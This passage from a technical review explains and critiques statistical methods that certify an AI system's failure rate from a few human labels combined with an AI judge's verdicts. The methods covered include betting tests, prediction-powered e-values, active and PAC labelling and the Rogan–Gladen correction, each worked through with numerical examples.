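The theorem assumes independent cases from one population. It also requires the logarithms of the factors to have a finite moment of some order above two, which limits how wildly they can vary. Finally, the gap in log wealth between the betting rule and the best constant bet in hindsight must grow more slowly than the number of cases. The universal portfolio satisfies the condition on the betting rule. It averages over all possible bets, giving more weight to those that would have earned more so far.

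The restriction to very small δ matters because dividing the wealth can increase how much the best weight has to earn. The total is at least one tenth of what any of ten equal accounts would have earned with the whole starting wealth. When δ is 0.1, the best weight therefore has to earn a factor of 100 instead of 10 in the worst case, which doubles the logarithm it has to reach. When δ is 10⁻¹⁰, the same division increases that logarithm by only a tenth.

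The number of extra labels is usually smaller, because accounts with neighbouring weights also grow. Suppose each of the ten accounts in the running example uses its best constant bet and grows at its average rate. The total then reaches 10 after about 240 labels, compared with 209 for the best single weight and 330 for human labels alone. With the judge that flags at random, it takes about 375 labels, 14% more than ignoring the judge. As δ falls, this excess can rise to about 330 labels, but the number needed without the judge grows without limit, so the excess becomes negligible in the theorem's ratio even though the extra labels are still needed.

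Learning the bets can also leave a test with less wealth than the best constant bet would have produced. According to a bound that Waudby-Smith and colleagues quote, the wealth of the universal portfolio after n cases is at least 1/(2√(n + 1)) of what that bet would have reached. For 200 cases this fraction is about 1/28, so the bound guarantees a required wealth of 10 only if the best constant bet would have reached about 280.

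For a fixed sample of 200 labels at δ = 0.1, the theorem therefore doesn't show that R-AutoEval+ beats human labels alone or a sensible guess at the weight. The limitations Park and colleagues list include the restriction to small δ and the need to fix the list of weights in advance.

### A simulated judge at three levels of accuracy

To show how the shares develop, Park and colleagues simulated a system with a true risk of 10% and a target of 12%. The judge reported the correct loss with probability 99%, 90% or 70%, and there were ten unlabelled cases for each labelled one. They started 100 weights with equal shares. Most of the wealth ended up around the following weights, shown beside those that the variance formula gives:

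| Judge's accuracy | Share of its flags that are correct | Weight with most of the wealth | Weight with the lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | about 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 50% | about 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 21% | about 0 | 0.15 |

The method found roughly the right weights without any information about the judge. The difference in the last row matters little, because even the best weight would reduce the variance by only 6%. In the same setting, R-AutoEval+ needed fewer human labels to certify the target than either R-Eval or R-AutoEval.

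However, the simulation allowed a long time for learning. Because the true risk was so close to the target, a test using only human labels would need at least 1,155 of them on average at δ = 0.1. The final shares are therefore weak evidence about a calibration that ends after 200 labels. The wealth also concentrated less around the best weight when Park and colleagues replaced the universal portfolio with the simpler betting rule behind the WSR bound.

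### Choosing a compressed language model

The main experiment concerns quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Park and colleagues looked for the smallest quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was at most 10% below the original's. They tested the versions in a fixed order, from largest to smallest, with δ = 0.1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the proxy labels. Park and colleagues weakened this model by quantizing it too, from 16 bits to an average of 6 or 4.

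In one comparison, with 150 human labels and five unlabelled questions for each, choosing by the raw average loss selected models that exceeded the 10% limit, whether the labels came from humans or the judge. The judge's labels gave worse results the more Park and colleagues had weakened the judge. The three betting tests stayed within the limit. R-AutoEval sometimes chose a larger model than R-Eval, so using the judge at full weight could be worse than not using it.

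Park and colleagues then varied the number of human labels from 100 to 300, with three unlabelled questions per label. R-AutoEval+ found smaller models than both other tests with the 16-bit and 6-bit judges, and did about as well as R-Eval with the 4-bit judge. The pattern was the same on a second set of questions, CoQA. These gains came from little unlabelled data, since with three unlabelled questions per label even a perfect judge can remove at most 75% of the variance.

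These results support the claim that the method adapts at an ordinary δ and with a few hundred labels, where the theorem gives no assurance. They are weaker evidence for the guarantee, so the case for validity here rests on the proof. The first comparison reports the worst of 500 runs after leaving out outliers, and the second reports averages over 100 runs. Neither figure is the share of runs that broke the limit.

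### Choosing a short prompt

In the other experiment, Park and colleagues searched 25 prompt templates for the shortest one that gave the 8-billion-parameter model a guaranteed accuracy on simple language tasks. They had 200 human-labelled cases, and nine unlabelled cases for each labelled one. They applied a Bonferroni correction, so each template had to pass at δ = 0.1/25 = 0.004, which means reaching a wealth of 250. They varied the judge's accuracy by putting between one and seven worked examples in its prompt.

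R-AutoEval+ selected shorter templates than R-Eval and R-AutoEval for every number of examples. The stricter δ probably helped, since dividing the wealth is a smaller relative disadvantage when the wealth must reach 250 than when it must reach 10.

The choice of target makes this comparison less informative. Park and colleagues set it to the lowest error rate, in steps of five percentage points, at which R-AutoEval with the strongest judge could certify at least one template. This favours tests that use the judge, because a test using only human labels may certify nothing at that target, and a test that certified nothing was assigned the longest template by default. A real user would also have to choose the target before seeing which targets the data could support.

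### Correcting the evidence instead of the loss

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, bring predictions into a betting test in a different way. Cases arrive in a stream, and the user asks for a human label on each one with probability π. Write e(L) for the factor that a true loss L would contribute and e(L̃) for the factor computed from the proxy loss. An unlabelled case multiplies the wealth by e(L̃). A labelled one multiplies it by

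[e(L) − (1 − π) × e(L̃)] / π.

The factor equals e(L) when averaged over whether the user asks for a label, because the terms with e(L̃) cancel. The wealth is therefore a valid e-value for any proxy.

The factor must not become negative, so π has to be at least 1 minus the ratio of the smallest possible e to the largest. Labelling few cases therefore requires small bets. To label 2% of the chatbot's answers, about 200 in 10,000, the user can bet at most 0.02 on each answer. At that limit, a single missed failure in the labelled sample would leave less than 0.2% of the wealth, so a sensible bet is smaller. With a bet of 0.01, a missed failure halves the wealth and a labelled false alarm multiplies it by 1.49. This is almost the same as R-AutoEval with a bet of 0.5, since there are about 50 unlabelled answers for each labelled one.

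The method is more flexible than its alternatives. The user can retrain the proxy on the labels collected so far and use the new version from the next case on, without setting any labels aside. The labelling probability can also vary from case to case. Because the method corrects the factor rather than the loss, it applies to any e-value that is a product of bounded factors, including those used to test for sudden changes in a data stream.

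Csillag and colleagues prove that, compared with labelling every case, their method lowers the growth rate by at most a constant times the average prediction error. This bound is useful when predictions are accurate, but it doesn't rule out a poor proxy doing worse than the human labels alone. R-AutoEval+ has a stronger result on this point, but only for very small δ.

In one experiment, Csillag and colleagues monitored a model that predicts forest type from map data, with human labels on 0.5% of cases. The goal was to raise an alarm if the error rate rose more than a set tolerance above its original level. When they gradually corrupted the data, their method detected the increase much sooner than a test that used only the labelled cases. Treating predictions as true labels triggered an alarm even earlier, before the error rate had crossed the limit.

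This method has to control the labelling, so a user who already has a fixed labelled sample cannot apply it directly. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) handles that case by replacing each missing label with a set of plausible labels and assuming the worst one in the set. For an average loss between 0 and 1, the upper bound includes the rate at which these sets miss the true label. More unlabelled data does not reduce this rate, so for an 8% target the sets would have to miss far less than 8% of the time.

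Several papers build on the same ideas. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses prediction-powered e-values to monitor systems that rely on an AI judge, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several judges with random human checks. *CELEUS* (2026) measures what the proxy contributes to a betting-based evaluation of language models. Scores from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reduced the number of cases that needed a true evaluation by 10–23%, compared with the same method without those scores.

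## Choosing which items humans label

Most of the methods so far give every case the same chance of a human label. For the chatbot, this means most human labels go to answers that are almost certainly fine. Of 200 randomly chosen answers, the judge passes about 182, and only about two of those are failures. The user can learn more from 200 labels by giving doubtful answers a higher chance of being labelled, or can accept the proxy's labels wherever its confidence is high and have humans label everything else.

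### Labelling with unequal probabilities

Suppose humans label each answer that the judge flags with probability 7.2% and each answer that it passes with probability 1.5%. In 10,000 answers one would expect:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |
| Human labels | 63 | 137 | 200 |
| Failures among the labelled answers | 28.8 | 1.5 | 30.3 |
| Weight of each labelled answer | 13.9 | 66.7 | |
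| Weighted failures | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The plain average of the human labels is 15%, three times the true risk. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each labelled case 1/π times, where π is the probability that the user labels it. A labelled failure among the flagged answers therefore counts as 1/0.072 = 13.9 failures. The weighted total is 500 failures in 10,000, or 5%.

The weighted estimate is unbiased because each case contributes L/π with probability π and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution is L. The proof requires π to be positive for every case that could be a failure, and its value to be recorded.

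The proxy can reduce the noise here too. For each case, define

q = L̃ if no human labels it, and q = L̃ + (L − L̃)/π if a human does.

The average of q is again L, whatever the proxy predicts. L̃ can be a probability of failure instead of a verdict. For this judge, the best values of L̃ are 45.7% when it flags an item and 1.1% when it passes one.

With the best proxy L̃, the probability π of labelling a case should be proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the loss among cases that look alike to the proxy. Each such case adds σ²/π to the variance, and a small increase in π reduces this by σ²/π² per unit of budget. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when this reduction is the same for all cases, which means σ/π is also the same for all cases. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) prove this rule for risk control in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*. If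 the proxy is not ideal, π should instead be proportional to its root-mean-square error given X, √E[(L − L̃)² | X].

For a loss of 0 or 1 with failure probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.498 for flagged answers and 0.104 for passed ones, which gives the 7.2% and 1.5% above. Since σ is largest at p = 0.5 and small for answers that are almost certainly good or almost certainly bad, humans should concentrate on labeling the answers whose verdict is least certain.

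When every item had the same 2% probability of being labeled by a human, the standard error was 1.26%, the same as from 298 human labels without the judge. The unequal probabilities still used 200 human labels but reduced the standard error to 0.99%, the same as from 486 human labels without the judge.

### A threshold that stays valid as labels arrive

Xu and colleagues put q into a betting test. Each new case, labelled or not, multiplies the wealth by

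1 − b(q − α).

The user may base π on what is visible about the case, but must set the bet b, the predictor L̃ and the rule for π using only earlier cases. If the bets are also suitably capped, the guarantee holds for any predictor, as in the earlier betting tests, and for any labelling rule. For bets of this form, the factor is algebraically the same as in the later method of Csillag and colleagues.

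Every candidate threshold has its own wealth, and each new case updates all of them. The user deploys the loosest threshold whose wealth, like that of every stricter threshold, is at least 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deployed threshold's risk never exceeds α. The chatbot could therefore start by withholding every answer and release more as labels come in.

The proof assumes that the risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The method can then deploy an unsafe threshold only if the wealth at the boundary between safe and unsafe thresholds reaches 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ.

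Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro show in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) that if a user instead keeps recalculating the threshold from a bound designed for one sample size, the risk will exceed the target infinitely often under mild conditions. They derive a safety margin that holds at all sample sizes at once when humans label all the data. They also point out that Xu and colleagues do not state in their analysis how quickly the risk approaches the target.

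### Why probabilities near zero are dangerous

If humans label some answers with probability 0.1%, a single failure that the proxy missed counts as 1,000 failures when a human labels it. The user must keep each bet b small enough that such a failure can't make the wealth negative. This limits b to 1/(1/π − α), where π is the smallest labelling probability in use and α is the target failure rate, so b can be at most about 0.001 here. With an 8% target, an unlabelled answer that the proxy expects to be fine then multiplies the wealth by at most 1.00008. If the proxy predicts no failures and humans find none, it takes about 28,800 answers for the wealth to reach 10, compared with about 1,900 if the minimum labelling probability is 1.5%.

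This effect already matters in the running example. The table compares three ways of allocating the same budget, each with its best constant bet. The last column gives the minimum average number of labels the betting test needs to certify the 8% target at δ = 0.1.

| Probability for flagged answers | Probability for passed answers | Standard error with 200 labels | Labels for the betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
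| 2% | 2% | 1.26% | 218 |
| 4.1% | 1.8% | 1.05% | 188 |
| 7.2% | 1.5% | 0.99% | 204 |

The rule that follows σ gives the most precise estimate, but a milder preference for flagged answers gives a faster test. Under the σ rule, when humans find a missed failure among the passed answers, the wealth falls by almost three quarters, even at the best bet. The optimality result of Xu and colleagues maximises a lower bound on the growth of wealth and assumes that the best bet is at most half the cap. That assumption fails with so few labels per answer.

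Giving an item zero probability of being labeled is worse, because human labels can never correct the proxy on such items. It is harmless only when the item's loss is known in advance. For example, an answer that the threshold withholds has a loss of 0, so it needs no label until the user considers a looser threshold.

### Simulated data and ImageNet

Xu and colleagues tested their method in a simulation and on ImageNet, with a risk limit of 10%, a failure probability of 0.05 and a budget for labeling 30% of cases. In the simulation, each case was positive with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the loss was 1 for a false positive. On ImageNet, the loss was 1 if the set of predicted classes missed the true one. Each run ended after 2,500 labels in the simulation or 3,000 on ImageNet.

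The experiments compared labelling everything, labelling 30% at random and two active methods. The first active method took σ and the predicted loss from a pretrained classifier, while the second kept re-estimating both from the new labels. In the simulation, both active methods came closer to the best safe threshold than random labelling did at every number of labels. They also did best on ImageNet, where their results were almost identical, so re-estimation added little. For every method, fewer than 5% of runs ever deployed an unsafe threshold.

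The results appear only as plots, so the number of labels saved isn't stated. The simulation also favours the active methods, because the predictor has access to each case's true probability. The paper mentions a predicted loss only for the active methods, so some of their advantage over random labelling may come from the prediction rather than the choice of cases. A 30% budget also keeps the weights small, and they would be about 15 times larger with the running example's 2% budget.

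### When judge verdicts also cost money

The rule for π takes the share of cases that humans label as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share from the two prices. If every case has the same labelling probability, that probability should be

√[ (cost of a verdict / cost of a human label) × E[(L − L̃)²] / (Var(L) − E[(L − L̃)²]) ].

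Humans should label everything if the proxy's squared error is close to or above the variance of the loss. The judge's raw verdicts in the running example meet this condition, with a squared error of 0.0575 against a variance of 0.0475. Replacing each verdict with its probability of failure reduces the error to 0.0316. If a verdict then costs 1 cent and a human label costs 5 dollars, it is best for humans to label 6.3% of the items, or one for every 16 verdicts. The ratio used so far, 50 verdicts per label, would be best only if a label cost about 5,000 times as much as a verdict.

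When the labelling probability can vary by case, it again rises with the proxy's expected error, up to a cut-off above which humans label every case. In a test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbots, this rule needed about 40% of the budget required with labels alone to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 with a root-mean-square error of 5 points. A larger language model provided the labels in place of humans, and a small one served as the proxy. Most of the gain came from using the proxy at all. Choosing which cases to label added much only when the researchers kept just the easiest and hardest quarters of the data.

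In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) recompute the labelling probabilities as labels arrive, within a fixed budget. Both papers aim to produce precise estimates, not to certify a risk limit. A user who needs a guarantee can use either paper's probabilities in the test of Xu and colleagues, but has to keep the smallest probability well above zero.

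### Accepting the proxy's label when it is confident

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents PAC labelling, a method for producing a complete dataset in which most labels are right. The method needs an uncertainty score for each proxy label, such as a language model's stated confidence.

1. Humans label a random sample of the dataset, which shows where the proxy is wrong.
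2. For each possible cut-off on the uncertainty score, the user computes an upper bound on the share of the whole dataset that lies below the cut-off and has a wrong proxy label.
3. Starting with the most confident labels, the user raises the cut-off until the bound exceeds a chosen limit, ε.
4. Humans label every item at or above that cut-off. The proxy's labels stand for the rest.

With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share ε of the finished labels is wrong. The bound for each cut-off only has to hold individually, for the same reason as in the fixed-order scan. The guarantee treats the dataset as fixed, and the only randomness is in which items are sampled. The guarantee still holds if the uncertainty score is poor, but humans have to label more items.

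The savings in the paper's tests, with ε = 5% and δ = 0.05, were:

| Task | Proxy | Errors of the proxy alone | Items without a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | GPT-4o | 38% | 14% |
| Misinformation in headlines | GPT-4o | 19% | 18% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | GPT-4o | 25% | 28% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | ResNet-152 | 22% | 60% |

The savings depend on whether a proxy's errors have high uncertainty scores, so a proxy with fewer errors did not always save more labels. For the same reason, combining models can help a lot. On the news articles, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between the two models, and with a new uncertainty score it saved 42%. Today's models make fewer mistakes, so they should save more. But even with a saving of 60%, people would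 still have to label 4,000 items in a dataset of 10,000, whereas the corrected estimate works with a few hundred human labels.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two cut-offs to divide items into three groups. A fast model labels the easiest items, a slower reasoning model labels the middle group and humans label the rest. The limit applies to the error rate on new data from the same population. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the method cost 78.5% less than labelling everything by hand, with an average error of 4.0% against a limit of 5%. Using humans with only one of the two models saved 71% or 67%, depending on the model.

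These savings depend on the assumed price of a human label, which Zeng and colleagues set equal to that of 32,768 tokens of model output. The savings also exclude the calibration stage, in which humans labelled about 90% of the sample.

The guarantee is less secure than that of PAC labelling. The main experiments use the normal approximation, and the error on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so many runs probably exceeded 5%, although small test sets explain some of the spread. The search for two cut-offs is also a concern, because separate bounds for each pair do not by themselves limit the overall failure probability to δ. Many different pairs can be the first unsafe one on some path through the grid, whereas on a single ordered list only the first unsafe setting can cause a false certification.

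Some users need only a reliable subset of the labels. Conformal Labeling, from *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), limits the expected share of errors among the labels it accepts. It uses a random sample with human labels to count the wrong predicted labels below each uncertainty cut-off. It then scales each count up to the new data, with a small allowance for sampling error, and picks the loosest cut-off at which the estimated errors make up no more than the permitted share of accepted labels.

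With 1,000 human labels and a 10% error limit, Conformal Labeling accepted 73% of an image classifier's labels on ImageNet and 55% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers to medical exam questions. The accepted labels had average error rates of 9.98% and 9.91%, respectively. Because these averages are so close to the limit, many individual runs must have exceeded it. The method's guarantee allows this because it limits only the average. If humans labelled the remaining 27% of the ImageNet photographs, about 7.3% of the finished dataset would be wrong.

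### Calibrating on a finished dataset

A dataset with few wrong labels can also serve to calibrate a threshold. Suppose its N cases are a random draw from the population, and at most a share ε of its labels is wrong, with probability at least 1 − δ₁. For a loss between 0 and 1, a wrong label changes the average loss by at most 1/N. So at every threshold,

average true loss ≤ average loss from the finished labels + ε.

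The user adds ε to the observed average and then computes the usual upper bound with failure probability δ₂. For a loss of 0 or 1, the user adds εN to the number of failures and then computes the exact binomial bound. The result can be wrong if either the label guarantee or the binomial bound fails, so the user chooses δ₁ and δ₂ that sum to δ. The label guarantee covers all thresholds at once, so a fixed-order scan needs no further correction.

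Suppose the finished labels show 500 failures in 10,000 answers, and δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.05. The upper bound on the risk is then:

| Share of wrong labels, ε | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 6.4% |
| 2% | 7.4% |
| 3% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 10.5% |

For the 8% target, ε can be at most about 2.5%. Candès and colleagues used 5% in these tests, so ε and the observed risk add up to 10% before any margin for sampling error. With ε at 5%, a target of 5% or less could not be met even if the finished labels showed no failures. More data does not help, because only the sampling margin shrinks as N grows.

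A user who wants to control the failure rate among released answers needs an even larger allowance. All the wrong labels could belong to released answers, so if the chatbot releases half of its answers, the user has to add 2ε.

Conformal Labeling cannot supply ε in this way because it limits the average share of wrong labels, without directly limiting how often that share exceeds ε. By Markov's inequality, keeping the chance of more than 2% wrong labels below 5% would require an average share of only 0.1%. The accepted labels also leave out the difficult cases, so they are not a random sample of the population.

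### When the finished dataset is worth using

Proving that the proxy labels are accurate enough also takes human labels. If a random sample contains no wrong proxy labels, the user needs about ln(1/δ₁)/ε human labels to establish the error bound ε. Certifying the system directly takes about ln(1/δ)/α if humans find no failures. Since ε has to be smaller than α and δ₁ smaller than δ, direct certification always takes fewer human labels when no failures are observed. For a 1% target with δ = 0.1, it takes 230 labels, while establishing ε = 0.5% with δ₁ = 0.05 takes 598.

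The finished dataset can therefore help only if the system fails fairly often and the proxy's confident labels are almost never wrong. Compare two judges on 10,000 answers, of which 500 are failures:

- The judge in the running example treats its passes as confident. Humans check all 875 flags, which removes the false alarms, and a random sample of 600 answers to look for missed failures. They typically find 6, so ε is about 2%. This takes about 1,420 human labels in total.
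- A stronger judge is unsure about 200 answers, half of them failures, and right about all the others. Humans label those 200 and check a random sample of 1,000, in which they find no confident errors. Here ε is 0.3%, and the total is 1,180 labels.

The next table shows each method's upper bound on the risk at δ = 0.1 for the same number of human labels. The other methods use those labels on a random sample. The betting row assumes the user knows the best constant bet, so a real test would give a somewhat higher bound.

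| Method | Running example, 1,420 labels | Stronger judge, 1,180 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, exact bound | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Corrected estimate, normal approximation | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Corrected estimate, betting | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| Finished dataset, exact bound | 6.4% | 5.7% |

For the judge in the running example, the finished dataset gives the worst bound. That judge passes 100 of the 500 failures, which are 1% of all 10,000 answers, so ε cannot fall below 1% as long as the finished dataset accepts the judge's passes. For the stronger judge, the finished dataset gives a smaller bound than human labels alone and probably a slightly smaller one than a real betting test. Only the normal approximation gives an even smaller bound, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

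Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compared the two approaches in an experiment. They tested coding agents until they could certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. Their PAC version adapts the method of Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, which keeps checking a minimum share of confident cases so that its guarantee holds at any stopping time. The averages were:

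| Method | True labels | Sessions run |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Corrected estimate with random checks | 896 | 8,943 |
| PAC labels | 3,297 | 6,291 |

Using PAC labels required more true labels than using no proxy at all, which Li and colleagues attribute to having to split both the permitted risk and the failure probability between the labels and the test. The corrected estimate saved about 70% of the true labels but required almost three times as many sessions, so it is worthwhile only when running a session takes far fewer resources than checking it. A stronger language model supplied the "true" labels. Li and colleagues used simple versions of both methods and expect tuning to improve them.

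A user who has the full labelling record can use inverse-probability weighting instead of adding ε, because PAC labelling gives uncertain items a labelling probability of 1 and confident items a known smaller one. In the running example, weighting the same 1,420 labels gives an upper bound of 5.6% by the normal approximation, compared with 6.4% from adding ε. Weighting estimates how many failures the confident labels miss, whereas adding ε assumes they miss as many as the guarantee allows. If a supplier guarantees a dataset's error rate but does not say which labels came from humans, adding ε is the only one of these methods the user can apply.

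## Estimating the judge's error rates instead

The corrected estimate uses human labels to measure how far off the judge is on average. The same labels can instead measure the judge's two error rates, TPR and FPR. With these rates, a user can work out how many answers the judge would flag if the chatbot were exactly at the risk limit. The chatbot passes if the judge flags clearly fewer than that.

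### Translating the limit into flags

The judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of the acceptable answers. For a system with risk R, the share of all answers that it flags is therefore

R × TPR + (1 − R) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.

If TPR is greater than FPR, this share rises with R. The risk is then below α exactly when the flagged share is below

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

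For the judge in the running example and a target of 8%, α′ is 5% + 0.75 × 8% = 11%. The chatbot's true risk is 5%, so the judge flags 8.75% of its answers, which is above 8% but well under 11%.

Solving the same equation for R gives

R̂ = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which is (0.0875 − 0.05)/0.75 = 5% here. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges.

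A user who knew both rates exactly would need no further human labels. With δ = 0.1, the normal approximation gives an 86% chance of certifying the chatbot from 1,000 of the judge's verdicts. The weighted prediction-powered estimate needs 200 human labels and 10,000 verdicts for the same power. In practice the user has to estimate the rates, which takes many human labels.

### The "Noisy but Valid" test

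In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the translated limit into a test that allows for uncertainty in the rates. Of the n labelled answers, n₁ are failures and n₀ are acceptable.

1. Estimate TPR as the share of the n₁ failures that the judge flags, and FPR as the share of the n₀ acceptable answers that it flags.
2. Compute α′ from these estimates.
3. Subtract a margin from α′. For δ = 0.1 it is 1.282 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀].
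4. Certify the system if the judge flags a smaller share of the N unlabelled answers than this cut-off.

The first term under the root is the sampling noise in the flagged share, and the other two are the noise in the estimated rates. Suppose the 200 labelled answers contain 10 failures and 190 acceptable answers, and the judge flags 8 of the failures and 10 of the acceptable answers. Then α′ is 11.2%, the margin is 2.3 points and the cut-off is 8.9%. The judge flags 8.75% of the unlabelled answers, so the chatbot just passes. If the judge had flagged 9 of the acceptable answers instead of 10, the cut-off would be 8.5% and the chatbot would fail. Only about 3% of the variance comes from the 10,000 unlabelled answers, so collecting more of the judge's verdicts would hardly reduce the margin.

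Feng and colleagues prove that the test's chance of certifying an unsafe system is at most δ plus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀. They don't give the constant of proportionality, so the size of the error is unknown. With 10 labelled failures, 1/√n₁ is still 0.32. This result is weaker than the "finite-sample Type-I error control" they claim, which would mean that the chance never exceeds δ at any sample size.

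The error can be large. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm but misses 20% of failures, and the chatbot fails 9% of the time. If the user labels 50 answers, there is about a 40% chance that the judge catches every failure among them. In that case the estimated TPR is 100%, the margin for the rates is zero, and the cut-off for an 8% target is about 7.7%. The judge flags 7.2% of answers, so the user will almost certainly certify a chatbot that breaks the limit. The probability of a false certification is therefore at least 38%, not 10%.

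Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for very small labelled samples or rare failures, and suggest exact binomial bounds as future work. A test using exact bounds is easy to construct, because α′ rises with both TPR and FPR, so exact lower bounds on the two rates give a lower bound on α′. But the test would have little power here. If the judge catches 8 of 10 failures and raises 10 false alarms in 190 non-failures, and most of δ is split between the two rates, the lower bound on α′ is about 6.5%, far below the 8.75% of answers that the judge flags.

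### When the test beats human labels alone

Feng and colleagues prove that, for large samples, their test has more power than a test on the human labels alone if and only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)].

For the running example at α = 8%, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 1.32, so the condition fails. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the test would need about 470 labelled answers to match the power of a test that uses only 200 human labels. If the judge's false positive rate falls to 1%, the left side is 0.624 and the right side is 0.617, so the condition barely holds.

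The weighted prediction-powered estimate improves on human labels alone with both judges. The table gives the power for the 8% target, calculated using the normal approximation, with 200 human labels, 10,000 verdicts and δ = 0.1.

| Method | Judge with FPR 5% | Judge with FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 75% | 75% |
| "Noisy but Valid" test | 49% | 74% |
| Weighted prediction-powered estimate, best weight | 86% | 97% |
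| "Noisy but Valid" test with known error rates | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The condition is slightly too strict about when the judge helps. The proof computes the labels-only test's margin from the variance at the true risk, but the labels-only procedure that Feng and colleagues describe uses the variance at the target, which is larger. With that wider margin, the test using human labels alone has a power of 64%. The judge with a false positive rate of 1% then clearly improves power, while the original judge still reduces it.

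The condition is easier to meet when failures are common. If a system fails 20% of the time and the limit is 25%, even the original judge satisfies it, with 0.56 on the left and 0.52 on the right.

Feng and colleagues call the difference between the second and last rows of the table the oracle gap, and prove that it never closes, however many verdicts the user collects. More labelled answers narrow it, and so do correct limits on the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues also propose choosing the mix of correct and incorrect answers in the labelled sample to minimise the noise. For the judge with a false positive rate of 1%, a sample of about 52 failures and 148 acceptable answers would raise the test's power from 74% to 91%. But a random sample would need about 1,000 answers to contain 52 failures, so this option makes sense mainly for a user who already has a stock of known failures.

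### Why the weighted estimate does better

The Rogan–Gladen correction and the prediction-powered estimate are more closely related than they look. When the user estimates both rates from the labelled sample, the judge's flagged share in that sample equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × (average L) exactly. Substituting this into the correction gives

R̂ = (average L over the n labelled cases) + [1/(TPR − FPR)] × [(flagged share of the N unlabelled cases) − (flagged share of the n labelled cases)].

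This is the weighted prediction-powered estimate with w = 1/(TPR − FPR). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives this link from the other direction. For the judge in the running example, this weight is 1.33. The best weight is 0.44, and any weight above 0.87 gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge.

The weight is also systematically wrong. It is never below 1, and it grows as the judge gets worse, when the user should rely on the judge less. If the judge is nearly useless, the best weight is close to zero, so that the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead divides by a number close to zero, which makes the weight very large.

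Putting w = 1/(TPR − FPR) into the variance formula gives, for large N,

variance per label = Var(L) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ².

This variance is 1/ρ² times the variance at the best weight, or three times for the judge in the example. The correction has a lower variance than the human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half, which means a label multiplier above 2. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the system it checks cannot have a multiplier above 2.

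Lee and colleagues state an equivalent condition in terms of the two error rates. None of the seven judges they checked on comparisons from Chatbot Arena met it, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Feng and colleagues' test starts from the same estimate and differs only in its margin. It multiplies the error in TPR by the limit of 8%, whereas the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate uses the actual risk of 5%. This is why the judge with a false positive rate of 1% only just meets their condition, even though its ρ² of 0.63 is well above one half.

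A weight this large can override direct evidence from the human labels. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a small model that detected hate speech was wrong on 41% of tweets, above the limit of 30%. Humans labelled 25 of its decisions and found 8 errors (32%), so there was no reason to certify it from the labels alone. But the judge had flagged 9 of the 17 correct decisions, an estimated false positive rate of 53%, which raised α′ to 67%. The judge flagged only 45% of the unlabelled decisions, so the test certified the model.

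Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels in large samples, the prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction even at w = 1, unless the judge is perfect. At the best weight, it matches maximum likelihood, which fits the risk and both error rates jointly to all the data. So the correction is inefficient because it uses the number of failures in the labelled sample only to estimate the error rates, not because it models those rates.

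Each of their simulations had 2,000 cases, of which between 20 and 200 had human labels. When the judge was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the weighted estimate. The gap was smaller for more accurate judges.

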